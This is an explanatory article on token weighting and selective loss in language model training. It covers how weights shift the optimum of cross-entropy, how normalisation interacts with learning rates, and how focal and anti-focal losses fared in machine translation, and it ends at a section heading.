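# Token weighting and selective loss in language model training

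## What does the standard training loss penalise?

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. It learns by predicting the tokens in a very large number of texts, and the standard method counts each prediction once. Token weighting makes some predictions count more than others. Selective loss is a form of token weighting that uses only weights of 0 and 1, so the model still uses tokens with weight 0 as context but isn't trained to predict them. Whether these methods help depends on what the standard method gets wrong, and the usual complaint that it treats all tokens equally is only partly right.

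At each position the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum. The training program then looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes minus its logarithm. That number is the cross-entropy loss, also known as the negative log-likelihood. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat: a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Over a text of N tokens the loss is the average

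$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token t after reading all the tokens before it. An optimiser nudges the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, in the direction that lowers this average, and moves on to the next batch of text.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) use the same loss. Pretraining applies it to a vast general corpus and produces a base model, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe as an approximation to the distribution of text in that corpus. SFT starts from the pretrained model and applies the loss to example responses, such as a good answer to a question or the execution of an instruction. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, place SFT between pretraining and later rounds of reinforcement learning,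 and write its loss as an average over the response tokens only. Ordinary SFT is therefore already slightly selective, because it uses the prompt as context but leaves its tokens out of the loss.

### A year and a comma

In the sentence "After a long siege, the city fell in 1453.", a half-trained model might give the comma and the year a probability of 0.05 each, with most of the remaining probability on "of" in place of the comma and "1463" in place of the year. (Real models often split a year into several tokens, but this example treats it as one to keep the arithmetic simple.) The loss on each of the two tokens is −ln 0.05, about 3.0 nats.

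The comma and "1453" also receive the same correction. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is p − 1 for the observed token and p for every other candidate. Training therefore pushes the logits of the comma and "1453" up by 0.95 each, and in each place it pushes the other candidates' logits down by a total of 0.95.

A reader would consider the wrong year a worse error than the missing comma, because the wrong year makes the sentence false, while the missing comma only makes it a little breathless. People who grade machine-written summaries make this distinction explicitly. For example, the annotation guide in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) counts an error as major if a newspaper would have to print a correction, as when a fire in Portland becomes a fire in Seattle, and lists a misspelt name as minor. In *Learning to summarize from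 human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues criticised the maximum likelihood objective, which is equivalent to cross-entropy loss, for not distinguishing between making up a fact and picking the less apt of two synonyms.

The loss also does not depend on how the model distributes the remaining 0.95 of probability among other tokens. If the model had put it all on "1452", "1952" or "winter", the loss on "1453" would still be 3.0 nats.

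### Equal coefficients, unequal pushes

The standard training loss is an average over N tokens, so every token's loss has the same coefficient, 1/N. The gradients still differ between tokens. Before averaging, the gradient on the observed token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so it is larger for more surprising tokens. Li, Larson and Leach (2026) open *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* with the common criticism that training objectives "treat all tokens equally", which is true only of the coefficients.

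| Probability of the observed token | Loss in nats | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

A token that the model predicts almost perfectly gets about a hundredth of the push that the comma gets. At the other end the push levels off while the loss keeps climbing: a one-in-a-thousand token costs more than twice as much as the comma and pushes its own logit only 5% harder. (How far the parameters then move is a further matter, since the push still has to travel back through the network.)

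In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of them, fell markedly for 26%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. The 51% are weaker evidence of wasted training than their share suggests, because tokens with consistently low loss contribute little gradient under the standard loss. Tokens like the 11% look like the bigger problem, because the model never learns to predict them and they keep producing large gradients whenever they appear.

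The standard loss is affected most by common patterns, which contribute many terms to the sum, and by surprising tokens, which each contribute a large term. In grammatical error correction, one area where researchers have checked, frequency and surprise don't track what people care about. *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important* (2022) reports that neither how common an error is nor how hard it is to correct determines how much it matters to people. Mistakes with "a" and "the" are very common but bother readers little, while spelling mistakes are easy to fix but annoy readers a lot. In a first attempt at weighting training tokens by importance, the model improved most on the errors with extra weight, though not by a large margin.

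The loss on a token, $-\log p_t$, does not account for how much it matters to get that token right. A comma can matter a good deal in a contract, and a year can be trivial in a footnote.

### The case for leaving the loss alone

There is a good reply to all this. Suppose that in some context the text continues with token k a fraction $P_k$ of the time, and the model gives it probability $Q_k$. The average loss in that context splits in two:

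$$-\sum_k P_k \log Q_k \;=\; H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can lower it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when the two are equal. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same split in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* and call the entropy the irreducible part of the loss.

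With enough data and capacity, the best model under this loss therefore matches the true conditional distribution in every context. If every text that leads up to the fall of Constantinople in these words continues with "1453", the optimal model gives "1453" a probability of 1. If writers use the comma nine times in ten, it gives the comma a probability of 0.9. The model gets both right, so there is no need to decide which matters more. Ranking errors by importance is useful only when the model cannot avoid making some.

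A second advantage of the optimum is calibration, meaning that outcomes the model gives a probability of 0.7 occur about 70% of the time. To explain why cross-entropy leads to calibration, Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all outputs above some threshold by a constant s, then renormalising. The slope of the loss at s = 1 equals, in magnitude, the model's miscalibration at that threshold. A miscalibrated model could therefore lower its loss by rescaling, and training will tend to find this improvement. They also reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A weighting scheme can lose this calibration, since weights can change the optimum as well as how quickly training reaches it.

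### Where the defence fails

The defence works only if a model has room for everything, and model capacity is finite. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and cites an estimate that storing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

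Pan and colleagues work out what a model of limited size should store if it is to keep the cross-entropy as low as possible. In their idealised version, fact i comes up with frequency $p_i$, and $D_i(m_i)$ is the avoidable loss that remains on it when the model devotes $m_i$ bits to it. With a total capacity of C bits the task is to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i\, D_i(m_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le C .$$

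Here, a fact's priority depends only on its frequency, $p_i$, and how easily it compresses. A drug dosage and a footballer's middle name have the same priority if they are equally frequent and compress equally well. The solution stores facts in order of frequency, down to a cut-off that moves lower as the model grows. The model learns grammar before any of these facts. In the same theory, the bound on the avoidable loss from syntax shrinks like $1/n$ with $n$ training sentences, while the bound for facts shrinks only like $1/n^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when rare facts make up more of the text. Experiments on synthetic data about individuals, some mentioned far more often than others, supported the predicted cut-off. Small models failed on facts below a certain frequency even after sufficient training.

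Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, use a different model and reach a compatible view, that language and reasoning take precedence over arbitrary facts because they affect the training objective more. Their main theorem implies that when memory is limited and few of the plausible statements are true, the loss-minimising strategy is to be confident in all the true ones and equally confident in some false ones. Expressing uncertainty about every statement would give a higher loss. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes work in which the proportions of a data mixture alter how much each unit of capacity can reduce the loss, so the best split of capacity between sources may shift abruptly. A token weight alters the same trade-off, so it might redirect capacity in the same way, but that is an inference from mixtures to weights.

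The capacity argument is now somewhat weaker for large models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out some reasoning. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success in two tries but as known only after four in four. But rare facts did much worse than popular ones on recall, often by more than 25 percentage points, and only slightly worse on encoding. Rarity therefore still hurts these models, mostly by making facts harder to recall.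 Wikipedia is also the text that developers are most likely to favour in pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about facts that appear on only one obscure page.

The optimum of the standard loss describes unlimited data, but a real corpus may mention a person's birthday once or never. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, from early in pretraining onwards. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from any pattern. A calibrated base model's error rate on these facts should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, give or take some small terms. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once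 serves as an estimate of how much the corpus leaves out altogether. Token weighting cannot supply these missing facts. It may help with a date that appears once, because doubling a token's weight adds as much to the total loss as a second copy of the token would.

The "true conditional distribution" in the defence is the distribution of the corpus, including its errors. If a tenth of the pages on the siege misprint the year, the ideal model assigns the misprint a probability of 0.1. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out", and Lin and colleagues point out that even heavy document filtering does not remove this noise, because good documents contain bad tokens.

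In fine-tuning, a demonstration is usually one valid answer out of many. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that SFT nevertheless drives the model towards probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on every other token at each position. Averaging over thousands of answers to the same question would recover the real distribution, but a single answer cannot. Li, He and colleagues add that a token to which the model gives low probability may be what the demonstration is meant to teach, a stylistic accident or a mistake, and that the gradient on the token's logit has a magnitude of nearly 1 in all three cases.

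Stiennon and colleagues compared summarisation models trained only on demonstrations with models trained further on human preferences between summaries. Judges preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size with supervised training alone, the figure was 43%. Between models of 6.7 billion parameters, differences in summary length explain about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. The preference training also replaced the whole objective and scored entire summaries, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap, if any, came from giving every token the same coefficient.

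### The weighted loss

Token weighting keeps the cross-entropy and changes only the coefficients:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t \log p_t, \qquad w_t \ge 0$$

Standard training sets $w_t = 1$ for every token and $Z = N$. Weighting changes the push on the observed token's logit to $w_t(1-p_t)/Z$. A method that computes $w_t$ from the model's predictions normally treats the weight as a constant when taking the gradient, so that the model cannot lower its loss by shrinking the weights.

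The normaliser Z is easy to get wrong, and it affects the overall size of the training step. If the year and the comma from the earlier example were the whole text, with weights of 4 and 1, setting Z = N = 2 would raise the year's push from 0.475 to 1.9 and leave the comma's at 0.475. The average weight would no longer be 1, so the model would take a bigger step overall, and a comparison with standard training would partly be a comparison of learning rates. Setting Z to the sum of the weights would instead raise the year's push to 0.76 and lower the comma's to 0.19, leaving the total unchanged. Li, Larson and Leach do the equivalent by rescaling their weights to an average of 1, so that the usual learning rates still apply. Lin and colleagues keep a fixed share of the tokens and divide by the number they keep, so at a share of 60% each kept token counts 1.67 times as much as in standard training.

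A program cannot tell from the text how consequential a token is, so every method uses a stand-in to choose $w_t$. The probability $p_t$ alone cannot distinguish the year from the comma, because it is 0.05 for both. The candidates are the token's difficulty for the model being trained; the predictions of a second model; the token's content, such as whether it is a date or a name; its role in the response, as part of the final answer or of the working before it; and the pretrained prior, meaning the probability the model gave the token before fine-tuning.

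## What does weighting a token change in what the model learns?

However the weights are chosen, they can change how fast the model learns some tokens compared with others. They can also change the probabilities the model ends up with, if the weight at each position depends on which token came next.

### The optimum of a weighted loss

Suppose that in a collection of family letters, a comma follows "her brother" 80 times out of 100, and the name "Tom" follows it the other 20 times. If a method gives names a weight of 5, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on a collection with 80 commas and 100 Toms. The model that minimizes the weighted loss therefore gives "Tom" a probability of 100/180, or about 56%.

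The general result takes one line of algebra. As before, $P_k$ is the fraction of the time that the text continues with token k in a given context, and $Q_k$ is the model's probability for it. Let $w_k$ be the weight that token k carries when it appears, and let $W = \sum_j w_j P_j$ be the average weight in that context. Then

$$-\sum_k w_k P_k \log Q_k \;=\; W\left[\,H(P^w) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^w\,\|\,Q)\,\right], \qquad P^w_k = \frac{w_k P_k}{W}$$

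Neither $W$ nor the entropy $H(P^w)$ depends on the model. The loss is therefore lowest when the divergence is zero, which means that

$$Q_k \;\propto\; w_k P_k .$$

The average pushes on Tom's logit give the same result. When the model gives Tom the correct 20%, the average upward push is 0.2 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the average downward push from the commas is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Without the weight, the upward push would also be 0.16 and the two would cancel. With it, Tom's logit rises until the pushes balance, which happens when Tom's probability reaches 56%.

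A model that always picks the likeliest token would now write "her brother Tom" every time, and would match the letters 20% of the time instead of 80%. This happens with any weight above 4 on "Tom", because a weight of w multiplies the odds of "Tom" against the comma by w, and those odds start at one to four. So giving more weight to "important" tokens can cause errors that the ordinary loss would avoid.

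The same thing happens with facts. After "the city fell in", some writers give a year and others write "spring" or "ruins". With a weight of 5 on years, a model at the optimum gives a year more often than the writers do, but it doesn't get a larger share of its years right, because "1453" and the misprint "1463" both carry the weight and the ratio between them stays the same. Accuracy can improve only when limited capacity or training keeps the model from reaching that optimum, in which case a higher weight might help it store a year it would otherwise have missed. If every text that reaches a certain point continues with "1453", then $P_k$ is 1, the weight cancels, and the optimum doesn't move.

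Selective loss can distort the optimum further. If a method gave every comma a weight of 0, the best model would assign Tom a probability of 1, even though the next token is a comma four times out of five. Training still lowers the probability of a token left out of the loss each time another token appears in the same context.

Some methods give each entry in the vocabulary a fixed weight, as does the training algorithm in *POTracker* (2026), a project on writing power-outage reports. A developer could in principle undo the resulting tilt toward higher-weighted tokens by subtracting $\ln w_k$ from each logit when the model generates text (1.6 for a weight of 5). This experiment would be easy to run, and any benefit that remained after the subtraction would have to come from better learning rather than from the tilt.

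### Weights set by the context

If every possible next token in a context has the same weight, the weight cancels out of the formula and $Q_k = P_k$. Multiplying the loss by 5 after every "her brother", whatever comes next, leaves the best prediction at 80% comma and 20% Tom. It only makes the model's errors there count five times as much in the loss, so training does more to reduce them.

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) sorts fine-tuning weights into those that rely mainly on the probability of the observed token and those that rely mainly on predictive entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. Entropy doesn't depend on which candidate appears, so Tom and the comma get the same weight. An entropy-based weight changes as the model learns, but the average push on token k's logit is still proportional to $P_k - Q_k$ and vanishes only at the true probabilities.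 Weights based on the observed token's probability, such as those in focal loss, shift the optimum because they differ between Tom and the comma.

A weight set by the context can do harm when the model is too small to fit everything. In the capacity problem of Pan and colleagues, the model stores facts in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent, until it runs out of capacity. Such a weight would multiply a fact's frequency, so raising some facts above the cut-off would push others below it.

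Weights for whole domains mostly behave in this way too, since a few lines are usually enough to tell a mathematics page from a news story. At the start of a page, however, the context doesn't yet reveal the domain, so the weight makes the model more likely to predict openings typical of the favoured domain. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) gives each domain a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its recent loss. In an experiment on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts knowledge text to one part mathematics, the ratio of the weights stayed close to the fixed ratios of 1:2 and 1:3. The final result was competitive with a fixed 1:2, so the rule found a usable ratio without a separate search.

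Extra weight on answer tokens also changes what the model learns at some positions and not at others. Once a response has reached "The answer is", every candidate for the next token is an answer token, so the weight cancels. Earlier, where the response could either continue its working or begin its answer, only the tokens that begin the answer carry the extra weight, so at the optimum the model would start answering sooner than its training examples do.

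### Weights from a frozen model

Some fine-tuning methods save a copy of the model before training begins, freeze it, and use the copy's probability for the observed token as that token's weight. If the frozen copy gives token k the probability $F_k$, the formula becomes

$$Q_k \;\propto\; P_k\,F_k .$$

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* and call such weights static. The target is the data distribution multiplied by the frozen model's distribution, then rescaled to sum to 1. If the frozen model assigns Tom five times the probability of the comma, the fine-tuned model again gives Tom 56%, for the same reason. Any token that never follows "her brother" in the data gets a probability of zero, however likely it was under the frozen model.

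Weighting tokens by the frozen model's probabilities can distort the target even when those probabilities are exactly right. If the comma's true probability is 0.8 and Tom's is 0.2, multiplying each by itself gives 0.64 and 0.04, and normalizing raises the comma to 94%. Hu and colleagues recommend static weights because they keep the target fixed, whereas weights from the evolving model make it sharper with every step. That is a real advantage, but the fixed target can still be overconfident, as it is in this example.

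The proof takes each context separately and assumes that the data contain a whole distribution of continuations for it. Fine-tuning data seldom do, because after the first few tokens of a response, the exact sequence so far has usually occurred only once in the dataset. In that case, $P_k$ is 1 for the demonstrated token, the weight cancels, and the optimal probability for that token is 1, as in standard SFT. The product formula applies to fine-tuning only insofar as the model makes similar predictions in similar contexts, as it might after "her brother" in a hundred different letters.

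### What a single training step aims at

Fine-tuning usually stops well short of any optimum, so the direction of each step matters as well. Xie and colleagues work out a target for one step. For an observed token y with weight w, the push on the logits is $w(e_y - Q)$, where $e_y$ stands for a probability of 1 on the observed token and 0 on all others. Ordinary cross-entropy towards some target distribution T would produce the push $T - Q$. The two are equal when

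$$T \;=\; w\,e_y + (1-w)\,Q .$$

When a token's weight is between 0 and 1, the training step is the same as an ordinary step towards a mixture of the observed token and the model's current prediction.

In the siege example, the model gives the year "1453" a probability of 0.05. Suppose it gives "1463" a probability of 0.90 and all other tokens a combined 0.05. In standard training, the target for "1453" is 1. A weight of 0.2 changes the targets to 0.24 for "1453", 0.72 for "1463" and a combined 0.04 for the rest, and reduces the push on "1453" from 0.95 to 0.19.

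The part of the target that copies the model's own prediction doesn't change the model, because the model already predicts it. A low weight therefore makes the correction smaller without adding a different one. If "1463" is the model's mistake, a low weight helps preserve the mistake. If the misprint is in the training text and the model was right, a low weight helps preserve the right answer but doesn't strengthen it. Xie and colleagues' method, Target-SFT, fills the rest of the target with predictions guided by a second model, called a teacher.

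The mixture T is a target for only one step, because it depends on Q, which changes after each step. With a constant weight of 0.2, repeated passes over the same sentence would still move the probability of "1453" towards 1, only more slowly. In a context with several possible continuations, the average step is zero exactly where $Q_k \propto w_k P_k$, which agrees with the earlier formula. The mixture account doesn't extend to weights above 1. A weight of 4 makes the same push four times as strong, but it would give "1463" a target of −2.7, which can't be a probability.

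Li, He and colleagues prove that a non-negative weight can't reverse the push on a token's own logits, but they note that this isn't a general limit on what training with shared parameters can do. Every token's gradient acts on the same parameters, so shrinking one gradient can change the direction of the combined update. A token with a weight of 0 can still become more or less likely because of what the model learns from other tokens.

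### When weighting is a change of learning rate

The divisor Z affects the size of the gradient. If selective loss divides by the full length of the text instead of the number of kept tokens, each kept token has its usual coefficient, so the total gradient usually shrinks.

An optimiser multiplies the gradient by the learning rate to decide how far to move the parameters. In plain gradient descent, halving every token's weight has the same effect as halving the learning rate. If the original rate was too high, halving the weights will look like an improvement, but the benefit comes from the smaller steps rather than the choice of tokens. This mistake is especially easy to make in fine-tuning, because smaller steps also disturb the pretrained model less.

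Most of the fine-tuning experiments described here use the AdamW optimiser, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. A constant factor on the loss therefore largely cancels out, but a factor that varies between batches, or drifts as the weights change during training, does not. For this reason, *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a paper about speech models, warns against reading ratios of loss coefficients as ratios of AdamW updates. It also points out that ordinary training already includes a varying factor, because averaging the loss within each batch makes a token in a batch of 500 trained tokens count four times as much as one in a batch of 2,000. The paper tests a fixed divisor as an alternative.

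The usual remedy is to rescale the weights so that they average 1. *POTracker* offers this as an option, and one version of Hu and colleagues' method does it within each response. But rescaling within each response gives a response full of doubtful tokens the same average weight as a response full of good ones, so the weights can no longer favour one response over another.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, tested whether rescaling explains the gains from weighting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, for one pass (epoch) through 100,000 worked solutions. They repeated the training with weights rescaled to an average of 1 within each batch or within each response. The scores are percentage accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, across five mathematics benchmarks.

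| Source of the weight | No rescaling | Average 1 per batch | Average 1 per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard SFT) | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Current model's probability (DFT) | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.5 |
| Current probability and entropy (IDFT) | 35.5 | 38.2 | 36.2 |
| Frozen model's probability (PriFT-prob) | 39.7 | 39.3 | 39.8 |

The lead over standard SFT remains after rescaling by batch, but the order of the methods is less certain. IDFT gains 2.7 points and moves from just behind DFT to well ahead of it. This gain is hard to explain by chance, because the standard deviation for IDFT across three repeated runs was about 1 point. Rescaling by batch also raised the share of problems that the DFT model solved at least once in 16 attempts, from 53.9% to 57.8%. Differences of a few points between weighting methods can therefore come from the divisor.

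Rescaling token weights to average 1 doesn't guarantee that the gradients keep the same total magnitude. If two target tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05, and each is weighted by its own probability, the rescaled weights are 1.90 and 0.10. The gradients on the two tokens' logits have magnitudes of 0.01 and 0.95 in standard training, and 0.02 and 0.09 with weighting. The total falls to about a ninth of its former value because weighting by probability shrinks the large gradients. AdamW will offset some of this reduction, but we can't tell from rescaling alone whether standard SFT had a suitable learning rate.

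There is some reason to suspect that it didn't. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on about 10,000 examples from the same dataset, with a fifth of the learning rate. Standard SFT scored 33.9% and frozen-model weights 38.7%, a gap of about 5 points, compared with 16 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments also differed in batch size, amount of data and how randomly the models chose tokens in the tests, so the learning rate isn't the only possible cause. Tuning the learning rate separately for standard SFT and for each weighting method would be a better test than rescaling the weights.

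### One pass or many

Weights matter less when a model can fit all its training data and trains on it for many epochs. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. By the end, the share of test images that a classifier labelled as dogs had no clear relation to its weights, and classifiers with different weights agreed on individual images about as often as classifiers that differed only in their random initialization.

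A network that can fit every example doesn't have to trade one off against another. It can reduce the loss almost to zero on both a cat with weight 1 and a dog with weight 256. Each training image has a single label, so $P_k$ in the formula is 1 and the weight cancels. When Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the labels, the weights still made little difference, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, brought back part of the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the weights' influence fades.

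The effect of the weights fades slowly. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas practitioners usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four. So even where the weights eventually stop mattering, they still have a strong effect when normal training ends.

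A model that reads a large corpus once, and cannot store all of it, is further still from the conditions under which weights fade. Fine-tuning on a small dataset comes closer, because a large model can memorise a few thousand responses if it sees them often enough. But Wang, Hu and Xie and their colleagues all trained for a single epoch, which is where weights should have most influence. Their results leave open whether the gains would last through several epochs. (The comparison with Byrd and Lipton is itself a stretch, from small classifiers to models that generate text.)

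Selective loss, which gives some tokens a weight of exactly 0, may keep its effect over many passes, while graded weights would gradually lose theirs. A token with zero weight never enters the loss, however many passes the model makes. Byrd and Lipton saw something similar when they removed some of the images of one class instead of weighting them down. The classifier's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't shift them back.

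## Should difficult tokens count for more?

A token's difficulty for the model is the easiest proxy for its importance to compute, because training already calculates the token's probability. Several losses give hard tokens more weight, on the theory that the model has little left to learn from easy ones. The idea comes from computer vision, where it worked very well.

### Focal loss

An object detector draws boxes around the cars, dogs and people in a photograph. The fastest kind checks about 100,000 candidate boxes per image, and nearly all of them contain only background. There can be a thousand background boxes for each object, and Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) blamed this imbalance for the poor accuracy of these detectors in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*. Suppose a detector gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on each of 1,000 background boxes and 0.1 on a single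 dog. The background boxes add 10 nats to the loss and the dog adds 2.3, so most of the loss comes from boxes that the detector already gets right.

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as p, the probability of the right answer, approaches 1:

$$\mathrm{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the value that worked best, the thousand background boxes contribute a total of 0.001 nats to the loss and the dog contributes 1.9. RetinaNet, the detector trained with this loss, beat the best published single-model results of the time.

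Text has an imbalance that looks similar. Su, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MiLe Loss* that the 135 most frequent tokens make up half of the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of English. They also found that LLaMA, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of about 4 on the frequent tokens that make up 80% of the text, and 14 to 16 on the rest.

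The analogy is loose, though. A background box has one right answer, and a detector that already assigns that answer a high probability gains little from more training on it. A token's frequency is a less reliable guide to how easy it is to predict. It can be hard to guess whether a writer will use "the" or "a", while the second half of an unusual surname is nearly certain once the first half has appeared.

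Focal loss is a function of p in its own right, so ordinary differentiation goes through the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ as well as the logarithm. The gradient on the observed token's logit then has magnitude

$$(1-p)^{\gamma}\left[\,1-p-\gamma\,p\log p\,\right].$$

If the training program holds the weight constant instead, the last term disappears and the magnitude is $(1-p)^{\gamma+1}$.

| Probability of the observed token | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Focal loss, γ = 2, weight held constant |
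|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Cross-entropy already pushes the token at probability 0.01 about ten times as hard as the token at 0.9, and focal loss raises the ratio to about 370. Below a probability of about 0.3, full focal loss pushes harder than cross-entropy, because raising $p$ now reduces the loss by lowering both $-\log p$ and the factor that multiplies it. The year and the comma from the siege example still get equal pushes, now 1.13 each.

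### Where focal loss leads

Suppose the words "the train was" continue with "late" 70% of the time and "full" 30% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "late" a probability of 0.70, while focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at 0.58. Once the model considers "late" more likely, focal loss gives each "late" in the data less weight than each "full", so their effects balance before the model reaches the true probability. If the weight is treated as a constant when computing the gradient, they balance at 0.57, where the odds of "late" are the cube root of the true odds.

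*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. A loss is strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise it. The paper also shows that the probabilities that minimise focal loss can be too high or too low. For instance, if one name follows 8.4% of the time and 900 other names share the rest equally, focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when the model gives the first name a probability of 10%.

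In the train example, the model still ranks "late" first, so a program that always picks the most likely token would produce the same text as before. But a program that samples from the probabilities would produce "full" 42% of the time instead of 30%, and the model's probability of 0.58 for "late" would be a poor estimate of how often trains are late.

### Opposite weights in machine translation

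In 2020, two groups tried focal loss in machine translation, and both found that it mostly made translations worse. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Token-level Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation*, wanted their Chinese–English model to use rare tokens more. The rarest 30% of its vocabulary made up 1.47% of the reference translations but only 0.48% of the model's. Focal loss with γ = 1 lowered BLEU on the validation set from 45.46 to 44.91. BLEU fell by 1.10 points on sentences richer in common tokens and rose by 0.01 on those richer in rare ones. When they added 1 to every focal weight, so that weights ran from 1 to 2, BLEU rose to 45.71. They concluded that common tokens need their full weight throughout training because they make up so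 much of the text.

They then based the weight on frequency alone. If c is a token's count in the training data divided by the median count, and A and T are constants, their two formulas are

$$w = 1 + A\,e^{-Tc} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = 1 + A\,c^2 e^{-Tc}.$$

The first formula gives the rarest tokens the most weight. The second gives the most weight to moderately rare tokens, and its weights fall back towards 1 for the very rarest, which may be noise. The team trained an existing model further with these weights and compared it with one given the same further training with equal weights. BLEU rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points across three language pairs, and by up to 1.7 on sentences with many rare tokens. The second formula did better on Chinese–English, which had the noisiest data, and the first did better on the other two pairs.

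Some of this gain could come from shifting the optimum toward rare tokens, since each vocabulary entry has a fixed weight. The weights ran from 1 to 2.72, so at the optimum they would have the same effect as adding up to 1 to the logits of rare tokens. That might help a model that underuses them, but it wouldn't need a new training loss. *Bilingual Mutual Information Based Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) criticizes frequency-based weights because rare tokens don't always stay difficult as the model improves, and because a count in the target language ignores the sentence being translated. It bases the weights on mutual information between the two languages instead.

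Raunak, Dalmia and colleagues (2020), in *On Long-Tailed Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, also wanted better rare words but turned the focal weight round. Their anti-focal loss is

$$-(1+\alpha p)^{\gamma}\log p, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

so the weight grows as the model becomes more confident. Their argument concerns beam search, which builds a translation by keeping the few best partial translations at each step. About 40% of the tokens in the translations it chose had a probability below 0.75. A loss that penalises such tokens heavily would, they argued, make the model's predictions too sharp for the search to work well. Across nine language pairs, anti-focal loss with α = γ = 1 raised BLEU every time, by 0.07 to 1.07 points. Focal loss with γ = 1 lowered it on seven of the nine.

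The scores are fairly consistent, but Raunak and colleagues' explanation doesn't match where the losses reach their minimums. For the late train, anti-focal loss is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.82, and focal loss with γ = 1 is lowest at about 0.62. Anti-focal loss, which they designed to keep predictions spread out, therefore has a minimum sharper than the data, while focal loss, which they blamed for sharpness, has a flatter one. Training may have stopped well short of either minimum, or a sharper model may suit a search for one best translation.

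Both groups' successful losses give every token a weight of at least 1, whereas plain focal loss gives almost no weight to the tokens that the model predicts well.

### Three reasons a token can be hard

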